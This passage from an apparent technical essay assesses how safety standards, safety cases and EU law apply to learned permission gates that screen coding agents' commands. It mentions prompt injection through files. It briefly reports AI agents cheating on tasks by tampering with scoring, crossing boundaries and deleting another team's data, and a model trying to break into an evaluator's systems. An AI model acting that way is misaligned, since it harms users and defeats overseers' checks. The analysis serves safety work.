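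Learned classifiers are also hard to verify because no line of code contains the decision. A reviewer of a shutdown program can find the instruction that compares the pressure with 2.6 bar and check it. A language model computes each decision from billions of learned numbers, which it also uses for its other decisions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) lists this inability to separate one behaviour from the rest among the obstacles to verification. A developer who retrains a model to stop it from treating "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push can't confine the change to that phrase.

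Structural coverage, the usual measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a program, also loses most of its value for neural networks. The standard highly recommends tests that run every statement from SIL 2 upwards and every branch from SIL 3 upwards. In a conventional program, these measures can reveal code that the tests missed, such as an alarm routine. A neural network performs nearly the same sequence of calculations for every input, so testing one harmless command might give nearly full statement coverage without testing any dangerous action. Researchers have proposed instead counting the artificial neurons that a test activates, but activating a neuron does not show that the classifier's verdict was right.

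Finally, the standard's evidence applies to an identified version of the software, while a company that uses a hosted classifier depends on whichever version the supplier runs. When Anthropic changed auto mode's default model, the new one may well have been better, but an assessment of the old one would not have covered it. This is the only one of the four problems that a contract could solve, by keeping the version fixed for a time.

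#### Operating history

The proven-in-use route suits a component that stays the same and does similar work everywhere. A permission gate does neither, and an operating history that omits unnoticed misses cannot show how often the gate fails. The third edition will not make this route easier for a classifier. According to IEC, that edition's software part includes the requirements of a 2016 supplement on reusing existing software and extends them to SC 3 and SC 4.

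#### Assessment of software built another way

The remaining route looks the most promising because the developers need not have followed the standard. They still need requirements as precise as the standard would have demanded, a documented design, and systematic tests and reviews of every part of the design and code. They must also identify every credible way the software could fail and show that functions the application does not need cannot interfere with safety.

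A general-purpose language model used as a gate has many unneeded functions, which counts against it. The gate only has to judge commands, but the model can also write poems, translate and follow instructions that it finds in text. An attacker can exploit this last ability by hiding instructions in a file. Anthropic sensibly limits the danger by withholding command results from the classifier, but this is not evidence that the other abilities are harmless. A much smaller model, trained only to judge commands, would have fewer unneeded abilities and would be easier to assess on this point, though it might understand users' requests less well.

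Adding a second model does not solve the problem either. The standard lets engineers treat two sufficiently independent elements of the same systematic capability as one element a grade higher, so two SC 1 elements can together support SC 2. This rule does not apply to two models that have earned no grade. Yang's tests also cast doubt on whether such a pair would be independent enough, because two Claude models missed many of the same dangerous actions.

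### Grading AI by its use and its technology

ISO and IEC published the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 in January 2024 to help engineers decide when existing standards can cover AI. It contains guidance, not requirements, and it notes that some functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI. It grades an AI component by its role in the system (usage level) and by how far existing standards can deal with the technology (technology class). The next table gives the usage levels, with coding-agent examples that do not come from ISO/IEC.

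| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, able to decide automatically | A model that blocks an agent's commands |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, unable to decide automatically | A model that warns an engineer of a fault in the gate |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A coding agent that writes the program enforcing a deny rule |
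| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A coding agent that writes a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | The coding agent under control, whose behaviour sets the demand rate |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A model in a sandbox with no connection to the gate |

The technology class depends on whether engineers can show that the AI has the properties a safety function needs. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation on the technical report, includes among these properties verifiability, robustness and whether anyone can specify what the AI should do. Engineers look for methods to establish them at three stages: acquiring the data, learning from the data and producing the output.

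In class I, existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review the AI. In class II, they are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would establish the necessary properties. In class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. The class depends partly on what engineers know, so a gate could move from class III to class II without any change to the model if researchers found a better way to verify it.

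Applying both gradings to three components gives different results for each.

| Component | Usage level | Technology class |
|---|---|---|
| Small fixed classifier that closes a valve, based on pressure and temperature | A1 | I, if the physics is well understood |
| Language-model permission gate | A1 | III on present evidence |
| Learned monitor that warns a pilot about "No Entry" signs | A2, or C if its failure would not make the risk unacceptable | Probably II |

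The small classifier has two inputs, pressure and temperature, and its parameters are fixed, so engineers can chart every combination of inputs and check which ones close the valve. ISO/IEC accepts that a model can be transparent and sufficiently complete when a known scientific relationship links its inputs to its output. Existing standards can therefore apply to a model learned from data. If the classifier had 200 inputs and no physical theory behind it, engineers could not check its decisions this way, and it would belong in class II or III.

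**The permission gate** is harder to classify. A supplier could argue for class II by pointing to known methods such as withheld attack tests, trial runs of commands and classifiers that abstain. The technical report also describes suitable architectures, which Egawa and Mariani summarise as a simple backup (which may take no action), a supervisor that keeps the AI within fixed limits, and redundant models that vote. They suggest using different teams, labelling rules and training data to make the redundant models more diverse.

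These methods can improve a gate, but class II requires a set of methods that together establish the necessary properties, and no published set does that for judging consent. Class III is therefore easier to defend for now, though reasonable assessors could disagree.

The sign monitor, which Pai used to derive a reliability requirement, has a narrower task. Engineers can define what a "No Entry" sign looks like, and the distances and lighting conditions in which the network must recognise it. Because the network learns from images and will make some errors, they still need methods beyond the existing standards, but they can specify what those methods must show.

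The usage level depends on how much a company relies on the component. If fixed rules and backups already make the risk from a coding agent tolerable, and the company adds a permission gate as an extra precaution, the gate could move from A1 to C. Level C covers AI that provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the accepted level of risk. If the company used the gate to justify weaker backups, it would be relying on the gate, and C would no longer apply.

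A monitor that only advises can also gain more influence than its grade suggests. If pilots stop looking for signs because the system usually warns them, a missed sign has much the same effect as a wrong automatic decision. An assessor should therefore check what people do when the monitor gives no warning, as well as whether they can overrule it.

### The third edition and the document it depends on

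The third edition of IEC 61508 will be the first to use technology classes to define its scope. Its general and software parts were still in development when voting on them closed in November 2026, so the 2010 edition remains current until the third is published, which is expected in early 2027.

The 2025 draft of the general part applied the standard directly to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It did not cover class III software, though a note allowed engineers to use SILs for the hardware that runs a class III model. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL-rated computer for a permission gate whose model had no recognised grade.

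The draft of the software part was less clear. Its scope listed class I, then classes II and III after a semicolon, without stating whether the standard applied to all three in the same way. Some words may be missing, because a literal reading would include class III software, which the general part left out. IEC's public summaries of the final text mention the technology classes but do not reproduce these clauses, so the treatment of class III remains uncertain until publication. Until then, the draft is not a sound basis for a supplier to promise compliance.

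TS 22440, which has the same title as the technical report, is the planned source of the extra requirements for class II. According to BSI, a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series. Part 3 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains worked examples, and its comment period closed only on 11 April 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements for use with functional safety standards, so TS 22440 and the new IEC 61508 depend on each other. If the new IEC 61508 is published before TS 22440 is complete, developers of class II software will know they have to meet TS 22440 before they can read its final requirements.

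Other changes in the software part are more immediately useful. Developers will have to analyse software failures while they design the architecture, instead of leaving this to the final assessment. The new edition also adds requirements for regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work, and for the tools for building safety software. The tool requirements could affect teams that let coding agents write their deny rules, even if no AI runs in the finished safety function.

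#### Attack

The third edition places only limited requirements on developers regarding deliberate attack. IEC requires them to consider malicious and unauthorised actions in the hazard and risk analysis. The series otherwise contains no binding requirements on attack and refers readers to security standards such as IEC 62443. However, the draft adds that developers must take protective measures throughout the system's life if a security assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable threat.

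Separating safety from security works reasonably well for a pressure vessel, where security staff can keep attackers away from the controller while safety engineers deal with faults. But prompt injection reaches a coding agent through material the agent has to read, and stopping the resulting action is the gate's ordinary job. A developer could list prompt injection in the hazard analysis, meet every other requirement of IEC 61508 and still have no evidence about how often attacks succeed. The National Academies want every learned component tested against attack as part of verification, which is closer to what a gate needs.

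### Aircraft and road vehicles

Aviation regulators classify software by the worst effect its failure could have, rather than by a failure probability. DO-178C, the guidance they accept for aircraft software, assigns each program a level from A to E on this basis. Level A, for failures that could be catastrophic, has the most objectives for developers to meet and the strictest tests. Developers may not convert a level into a failure rate, because no accepted method can estimate the probability of remaining software errors with enough confidence. Butler and Finelli reached much the same conclusion about the strictest reliability targets in 1993.

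This approach avoids false precision, but it suits a learned component poorly. Developers of conventional software try to remove every error they find, whereas developers of a sign detector expect it to miss some images and need to know how many misses are acceptable. Pai's limit of 0.0002 per sign sets that number, but DO-178C does not provide for such a figure. The standard could govern the code that runs the network, but that code might perform every calculation correctly while the network failed to recognise the sign. Egawa and Mariani listed AS6983, a separate process standard for AI in aviation, among the documents in preparation in 2022.

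Road-vehicle standards deal with this problem more directly. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. As *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains, engineers grade each hazard, and the requirements that address it inherit the grade. As in IEC 61508, the grade determines how strongly the standard recommends each development method.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, because the intended function is not good enough for the situation. For example, a camera system may work as its developers built it but fail to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. Engineers first identify the conditions that trigger such failures and improve the system where they can. They then search for unforeseen hazardous situations and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this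 work to AI in road vehicles, including its training data and monitoring after deployment.

ISO 21448 describes a permission gate's typical failure better than IEC 61508 does. When the gate classifies a vague remark as consent, the computer and the model have both worked as designed, and the vague wording is the triggering condition. A company could use the standard's method by listing such conditions, measuring the miss rate for each and continuing to look for new ones. The company could not claim compliance, because the standard covers road vehicles, and it would still have to set its own limit on the remaining risk. The method would at least stop the company from treating every miss as a bug that needs no further attention once fixed.

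### Whether a learned model needs its own SIL

When a learned model makes the decisions for a function that needs a safety integrity level (SIL), someone has to decide how to count the model's errors. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband, of the rail company Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the certification company TÜV Rheinland, argue that the function's SIL does not depend on the technology. They treat the control system as a black box and set its SIL from the consequences of failure. For the same hazard, a neural network therefore needs the same SIL as relays would, and only the method of assessment differs.

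They propose giving the model part of the permitted failure probability. For a SIL 1 function in low-demand operation, the limit is 0.1. Engineers might allow 0.05 for hardware failures and 0.05 for the model. In a simple example, the model sorts objects into two groups using a single measurement, and its share has to cover

*α* + 2*γ* = 0.05,

where *α* is the probability of a dangerous misclassification. Braband and Schäbe calculate *α* from pessimistic estimates of the model's parameters, and 2*γ* allows for the chance that those estimates were not pessimistic enough. One possible division is 0.025 for *α* and 0.0125 for *γ*.

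Under this budget, auto mode's 17 per cent miss rate for real overeager actions would exceed the whole function's allowance, even before counting hardware failures. Its 5.7 per cent miss rate for artificial data leaks would slightly exceed the model's share. This comparison favours the gate, because a busy coding agent doesn't qualify for the low-demand scale.

A budget makes sense only if engineers know the model's failure probability. Braband and Schäbe can calculate theirs because they assume that the measurement follows a normal distribution in each group, which they say real applications would have to justify. They leave as a research challenge the slightly harder case of two groups of points on a plane, with no known model of how the points arose. They write that if nobody can make a sound safety argument for that case under assumptions engineers can check, at least some kinds of AI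 are unsuitable for safety functions. A permission gate is much further from a solution because it reads sentences and commands of almost unlimited variety.

A deeper objection to the budget is that Braband and Schäbe count the model's errors as random failures, but a gate's misses are almost all systematic, so its miss probability depends on the requests it receives. A company can reasonably assign part of its failure budget to a gate if it has measured the gate on its own work and that work stays much the same. A miss probability measured across the supplier's customers is a poor substitute.

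The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 appears to discourage any such use, since it marks artificial intelligence as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. Braband and Schäbe point out that this entry concerns systems that use AI to correct their own faults, which could make their behaviour unpredictable. They do not think it rules out AI that performs the safety function in normal operation. That reading is fair, but the concern about unpredictable behaviour still applies to a language model. Braband and Schäbe respond that behaviour need only be statistically predictable, which again raises the question of whether the statistics hold for the next user.

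The National Academies' findings seriously challenge the use of a single error budget, although the Academies take no explicit position on SILs. They conclude that today's learned components do not yet meet the standards expected of safety-critical systems, because the statistics behind them give too little weight to unusual cases. Training usually reduces the average error, which can be low even if a model does badly on rare cases, as long as it does well on common ones. If the rare cases become more common, the error rate rises even if the model has not changed.

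The National Academies propose cataloguing situations and setting an accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where errors would do more harm. A separate team would collect the data for checking the results. The invented company also sets stricter limits for worse harms, but it groups dangers only by severity, as minor, serious or grave. A catalogue for a permission gate would also need entries for ambiguous wording, near-identical names and repeated attempts after a block.

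A system in an open environment will meet things that no catalogue contains, so the National Academies also want each component to recognise unfamiliar inputs. They concede that developers cannot check before release whether the unfamiliar examples in their tests resemble those the system will meet later. This is a serious limitation for a gate whose users keep inventing new requests.

Under both positions, the function needs a reliability target based on the possible harm. They differ on whether one probability can describe the model's contribution. For permission gates, the National Academies have the better argument, because the miss rates published for auto mode range from about 6 to 81 per cent, and no single rate would accurately represent the model's contribution.

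Braband and Schäbe offer another option that avoids the dispute for some hazards. A simple conventional system with the necessary SIL can check the AI's dangerous decisions and prevent the harmful ones, so the AI itself needs no SIL. As with the Simplex architecture, this works for a coding agent only where a fixed rule can determine whether an action is dangerous, not where the danger depends on the user's consent.

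### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Developers can make one without having followed the methods in a standard's tables. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), published by the IET, a British engineering institution, says that the methods used to build AI are very different from those that conventional standards recommend, so developers will need alternative safety arguments. It also says that British regulators allow an argument from first principles where no suitable standard or code of practice exists.

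Suppose the invented company wants to argue that its agents will destroy live customer data no more than once in 1,000 days. It has restricted the agents' database permissions and tested the gate on the dangerous actions the agents can still take.

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attempt this nine times a day | Logs of commands and blocks | Attempts that nobody recognised as dangerous |
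| Permissions stop 99% of attempts | Account settings and trial commands | A second login with wider permissions |
| The gate misses fewer than 1% of the rest | 299 representative actions with no misses | Test actions that were too easy, or a new model |
| Half of the misses cause lasting loss | Practice recoveries from backup | A backup that the agent can also erase |

Multiplying the claims gives 9 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00045 losses a day, or about one every 2,200 days. That is less than half the rate the company's limit allows. But if the permissions stopped only 90 per cent of attempts, the company could expect a loss about every 220 days. The table lets an assessor challenge the figure for permissions directly, which a certificate for the classifier alone would not.

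UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires a safety case. The National Academies present it as a good example because developers must support every claim with evidence and reasoning. Braband and Schäbe were less satisfied with the 2019 draft, which set out what developers had to argue but not how to argue it. Its preface stated that conformance would not guarantee a safe vehicle. An assessor can therefore judge whether the argument is thorough without establishing that the vehicle is safe.

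AMLAS, a method for machine learning components, gives more help with the safety argument itself. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. Developers define the component's role, set its safety requirements, manage the data, train the model, verify it and deploy it. At each stage they fill in a standard argument pattern with their evidence. If verification shows that the model misses a requirement, they return to an earlier stage.

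The data stage of AMLAS would be especially useful for a permission gate. It requires data that are relevant to the intended use, accurately labelled, suitably balanced and complete enough to cover the situations the component will encounter. A developer would have to explain, for example, why a test on obvious deletions should count as evidence about ambiguous ones.

AMLAS cannot correct a bad requirement, because it assumes the component's safety requirements are right and leaves their justification to the wider safety case. Imrie and colleagues adapt AMLAS to a simulated delivery vehicle that learns by trial and error. One of their requirements forbids collisions with an obstacle and attaches a probability of 0.1, without making clear whether that is the chance of hitting the obstacle or avoiding it. It presumably means that the chance of a collision must stay below 10 per cent, but developers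 could produce a well-structured argument for either reading.

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the product approved, and can choose which claims, evidence and doubts to include so that the case supports approval. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because those involved assumed from the start that it was safe.

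The objection is especially strong for permission gates, because their published miss rates differ so much. A supplier could cite the 11 per cent from Anthropic's experiment with obvious commands, count failures per agent instead of across the whole fleet, and leave out the exempt file edits. Each choice might have a plausible explanation, but together they could make an unsuitable gate look acceptable. Conventional standards do not fully prevent this either, since the people applying them also choose the hazards and the unit of measurement, but the methods these standards require make some omissions easier to notice.

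A company can make it harder to tailor a safety argument to the conclusion it wants by defining the harm, the unit of measurement and the acceptable limit before anyone tests the gate. It can then assign a separate team, with its own data and the authority to delay release, to try to refute the argument. For the company's claim about customer data, the team would first look for a second login and for a backup that the agent can access.

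## When the law treats the classifier as a safety component

A company that writes a safety case for its permission gate usually does so by choice. In the European Union, the law can require similar work if the classifier counts as a "safety component". The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include some safety components. A classifier that stops an industrial robot will often be high-risk, and one that approves commands to a waterworks may be. One that approves a coding agent's commands usually will not be.

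### The definition applied to three classifiers

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, revised the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A part of a product or AI system is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. The supplier's instructions, sales material and technical documents establish what the part is intended to do.

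A classifier that meets the definition is high-risk only if Article 6(1) or 6(2) of the Act also covers it. Article 6(1) covers safety components of products, such as machinery and lifts, that fall under the EU product laws listed in Annex I and must undergo outside assessment. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure.

| | Stops an industrial robot | Permits commands to a water or power system | Permits a coding agent's commands |
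|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a product or AI system? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meant to protect people or property? | Yes | Yes, if it blocks physically dangerous commands | Unclear, because deleted data may not count as property |
| Would failure endanger them? | Yes | Yes | Rarely people; unclear for data |
| Route to high-risk status | Article 6(1) | Article 6(2) and Annex III | None in ordinary use |
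| High-risk? | Yes, if machinery law requires outside assessment | Yes, if the operator is a designated critical entity | No |

#### The robot

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include a nearly identical case, a vision system that detects a person in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop. The Commission also counts false negatives as malfunctions, so a miss is relevant to the second test even if the model ran as designed. The distinction in road-vehicle standards between a malfunction and an inadequate function therefore makes no difference here.

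The guidelines date from May 2026, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft on 12 November. They will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

#### The water or power system

According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft guidelines set three conditions for this route. The classifier must be a safety component, it must help manage or operate a listed type of infrastructure, and a national authority must have designated the operator as a "critical entity". If a small water company without that designation used the same gate on the same pumps, the gate would not be high-risk, even though a miss could damage the pumps just as much.

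The component must also protect the infrastructure directly. *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples from the European Commission, classifies an AI pressure sensor for drinking water as high-risk. It excludes a system that only warns a grid's control centre of a likely outage, because the operators decide what to do and have other safeguards. A permission gate that blocks a command to open a valve intervenes more directly than either of these systems.

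The gate may be high-risk even if independent pressure trips already protect the plant. The Commission classes a system that detects overweight loads on bridges as high-risk, although the bridge can operate without it, and compares that system to an emergency button. The gate's supplier could argue that the trips make the gate only an extra precaution, and the Commission accepts similar reasoning for a tool that predicts when gas pipelines need maintenance. The examples do not follow a single principle, but a gate resembles the emergency button more than the maintenance tool.

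Components used solely for cybersecurity fall outside the infrastructure category. This exclusion might cover a gate that blocked only intruders' commands, but it would not cover one that also blocked an agent's own mistakes. The exclusion does not apply to regulated products, where the European Commission would treat a cybersecurity component as a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property.

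#### The coding agent

The definition of a safety component expressly covers a component of another AI system, so a coding agent's gate meets the first part of the definition, but whether it meets the rest is doubtful. The Commission's draft excludes purely financial loss and reputational harm, and its examples of safety functions concern physical damage. The part on product safety does not address deleted data. If an agent deleted a company's customer database, a court might treat the database as property or regard the loss as financial.

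A supplier could also present the gate as a convenience that spares users from approving each command. The amended Article 6 excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger "health and safety". That exception does not mention property, although the definition of a safety component does, so it is unclear whether the exclusion applies to a "convenience" gate whose misses destroy only property.

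For ordinary software work, the gate is not high-risk even if it is a safety component. A coding agent on a developer's computer is not normally part of a product that needs outside assessment under the Annex I laws, and writing software is not a use listed in Annex III.

Whether a gate counts as high-risk can depend on the agent's job. If a designated electricity company lets the agent send commands to its grid, the gate may become high-risk under Article 6(2) of the EU AI Act. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in this way takes on the legal duties of its provider, the Act's term for the supplier. The original supplier must then give the company technical documents, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes. For a gate, that should include the kinds of dangerous action it tends to miss. The original supplier is exempt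 from this duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

### What high-risk status requires

The AI Act does not set a numerical reliability requirement for any of these classifiers. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and the instructions must state the accuracy and how the supplier measured it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and backups or fail-safe plans may be part of this. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and probability thresholds that the supplier defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose.

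The supplier therefore chooses the figure, and a poor choice could make the requirement almost meaningless. Where dangerous commands are rare, a gate that approved every command could meet a 99 per cent accuracy threshold. An authority could object that overall accuracy is not an appropriate metric for a safety component. To choose a better one, the supplier would have to derive a permitted miss rate from the level of harm that is tolerable, and the Act does not explain how to do this.

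Article 14 requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system be able to override its output and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. For a gate, the safe state normally means holding commands back. The overseers must also understand the system's limitations and be alert to the tendency to trust it too much. These requirements enable people to intervene but do not ensure that they will notice when the classifier misses something.

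The supplier of an infrastructure gate would carry out the conformity assessment itself. Biometric systems are currently the only Annex III use that can require an outside assessor, as the European Union confirms in its explanation of how assessors will be designated. The law would therefore require evidence about a power grid's gate, but would not require anyone independent to examine the gate before sale.

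### The Machinery Regulation's machine-learning category

The robot's classifier is also subject to the EU's Machinery Regulation, which was adopted in 2023 and will replace the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, with no transition period. The regulation divides higher-risk machinery into two lists, Parts A and B of its Annex I, as Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) explains. Manufacturers of Part A products must always involve an outside assessor, known as a notified body. Manufacturers of Part B products need one only if they have not fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to show compliance.

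One new entry in Part A covers safety components that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Another covers machinery with such a system built in.

It is unclear whether a model frozen after training has "self-evolving behaviour". The law firm Gowling WLG takes the broad view that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions needs assessment by a notified body. But it also describes a requirement that such machinery stay within defined limits however its behaviour evolves in operation, which would be pointless for a model that cannot change.

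The narrower reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better, because a robot's classifier with fixed parameters may make mistakes, but its behaviour is not evolving. The broad reading fits the purpose of outside assessment better, because such a classifier can be just as hard to inspect as one that keeps learning and can have the same gaps in its training data. A cautious manufacturer would settle the question with a notified body before designing the machine.

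The answer affects some robots more than others. Part B also lists protective devices that detect the presence of people, so a classifier sold separately for that purpose is on one list or the other even if it is frozen. The European Commission would treat products on either list as high-risk, even when the manufacturer may use harmonised standards instead of an outside assessor. But if a manufacturer built a frozen classifier into a robot on neither list, the narrow reading would mean no compulsory outside assessment and no high-risk status.

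### What is in force in December 2026

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amended definition of a safety component |
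| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its machine-learning category |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as the water or power gate |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products under Annex I |
| By 2 August 2028 | AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

Classifiers already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

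The July amendments also moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act's Annex I. Article 6(1) still determines whether a robot's classifier is high-risk, but Articles 9, 14 and 15 no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those articles. Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

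Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that this leaves a gap of about two years without binding AI-specific rules, and that standards cannot create protections missing from the law. Its example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague, with no record of why the brake did not engage. The concern about voluntary standards is fair, but the decision to move machinery did not by itself create the delay, because the AI Act's duties for products under Annex I would not have applied before August 2028. The move will weaken protection if the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker requirements.

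### Aircraft and trains

European aviation law is tied less closely to the AI Act than machinery law is. When the Commission makes detailed rules about AI safety components in aviation, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account". For machinery, it must ensure that the new rules reflect those requirements, and it has a deadline. The European Union says the aviation rules should respect the sector's technical features and not interfere with its existing authorities and assessment methods.

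An advantage of this approach for a component such as Pai's detector of "No Entry" signs is that aviation already has a method for deriving a permitted failure rate from the severity of the harm. The AI Act requires only an appropriate level of accuracy. The weakness is that the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account but may depart from them.

The Commission's draft classes an AI system that monitors a train's speed limits and prevents collisions as a safety component, so the definition covers learned software in a protective role. The evidence such a system needs will still depend mainly on rail law, which continues to govern the sector.

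### Where the supplier's own terms decide

No product-safety law sets a miss rate for an ordinary coding agent's gate or requires anyone to measure it. The supplier's promises depend on its contract and documentation. A published test result is only evidence of past performance, so a customer who wants a guarantee has to get it into the contract. The guarantee would need to specify the dangerous actions covered, the permitted miss rate, the unit of measurement and the classifier version.

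Suppliers of these agents do have other legal duties. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine those models' developers since August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. Such questions may help the Commission find a weak gate after an incident, but they do not give customers a reliability figure beforehand.

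Documentation can also change a gate's legal position. If a supplier presents a system as suitable for almost any work, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the European Commission would count those uses as part of its intended purpose. Forbidding use in power plants in the terms of service would not help if the supplier's advertisements showed the agent running one. A supplier that wants to stay outside the high-risk rules has to state the same limits everywhere it describes the system.

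### Should the law cover coding-agent gates?

The best argument for extending the law is that a gate's misses can harm people who did not choose the gate. A customer whose records an agent deletes never saw the supplier's test results or agreed to its terms. Uuk also describes an open letter in which several civil-society groups complain that the most demanding duties on AI developers rest on the developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. The letter concerns the most advanced models in general, but the complaint also applies to gates because suppliers ran or commissioned most of the published tests.

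The EU's reasons for narrowing its definition in July weigh against treating these classifiers as safety components. It found that the old wording risked classing systems as high-risk without enough danger to justify it, and that compliance cost more than expected. When a coding agent's gate misses an action it should have stopped, the usual result is a lost afternoon of work, not a death. A legal requirement would also take effect before there is a standard for assessing models that judge consent, so suppliers might produce extensive paperwork that gives little evidence of how often their gates fail.

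A badly designed rule could reduce safety. If the duties applied only to agents with a gate, a supplier could avoid them by removing the gate and leaving users to approve commands themselves or switch off the checks. Basing the duties on what an agent can damage, whether or not it has a gate, would prevent this. The supplier of an agent with access to a hospital's live records would then need evidence of adequate protection, whether from a classifier, restricted permissions or both.

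A duty to publish miss rates is easier to justify than a single legal maximum. A gate's miss rate depends so much on the kind of danger that one maximum would be too strict for some users and too lax for others. Suppliers could report the rate for each kind of danger, with the number of cases, the version tested and any actions that bypass the gate. This would cost much less than certification and give customers figures to compare with their own limits.

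## Re-examining the classifier after changes

A miss rate describes one version of a classifier, checking one agent's actions in one setting. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, and noted that its published test data covered only Claude Code. The company had used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but the miss rates measured in Claude Code do not apply to the other apps. A mistake can also be harder to undo in an app that sends email than in one that edits files.

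### Which evidence each change invalidates

The harm rate is the demand rate *D* multiplied by the miss probability *m* and by *c*, the probability that nothing later prevents the harm. The tests a team has to repeat after a change depend on which of these terms the change affected.

| Change | What moves | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier model | *m* and the false-alarm rate | Miss tests for every kind of danger, and the false-alarm test |
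| New prompt or threshold | *m* and the false-alarm rate | The same tests |
| New supervised agent | *D*, and *m* if the agent makes different kinds of mistake | The demand estimate, and a miss test on the new agent's own actions |
| New tools | *D* and *c*, and *m* if the tool's actions are unfamiliar or skip the classifier | A check of which actions reach the classifier, a miss test on them, and practice recoveries |
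| New environment | All three | The demand estimate, a miss test on local actions, and practice recoveries |
| New attacks | *D* and *m* | Red-teaming with the new attacks |

Some changes need no new test of the classifier, but an old test result may no longer be good enough after them. For example, if the invented company keeps deleted files for 7 days instead of 30, only *c* rises, which lowers the permitted miss probability.

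If the classifier produces a numerical score, the team can check a new threshold by applying it to the scores from the last test. A new prompt changes the scores, so the team has to run the test again, even after a small edit. The model processes the whole prompt for every decision, so a sentence about deleting branches could affect its decision on a request to cancel a job.

The environment can change without anyone intending it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes a test at the UK's AI Security Institute in which a setup error had made the task impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. An expired password or a broken tool could put a company's agent in a similar position, and *D* would rise even though neither the agent nor the classifier had changed.

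New attacks can likewise raise the miss rate of an unchanged system. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its safety tests on AI models, lists 19 red-teaming competitions that the company has run since September 2024 to collect new attacks. A classifier's results against attacks from several months ago are weak evidence of how well it stops current ones.

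### How far the demand rate depends on the agent

Gray Swan also measured how often 20 models cheated when they worked as agents on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest average rate over 25 scenarios, cheating in 0.8 per cent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest, 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free space in a shared store of build files, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using.

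The higher rate is about 78 times the lower one. Suppose the invented company replaced the most honest of these agents with the least honest, and dangerous actions increased in the same proportion. Demands would rise from 100 a day to about 7,850, and the permitted miss probability would fall from 0.0001 to about 0.0000013. A classifier that only just met the old limit would allow a lasting harm every 13 days instead of every 1,000.

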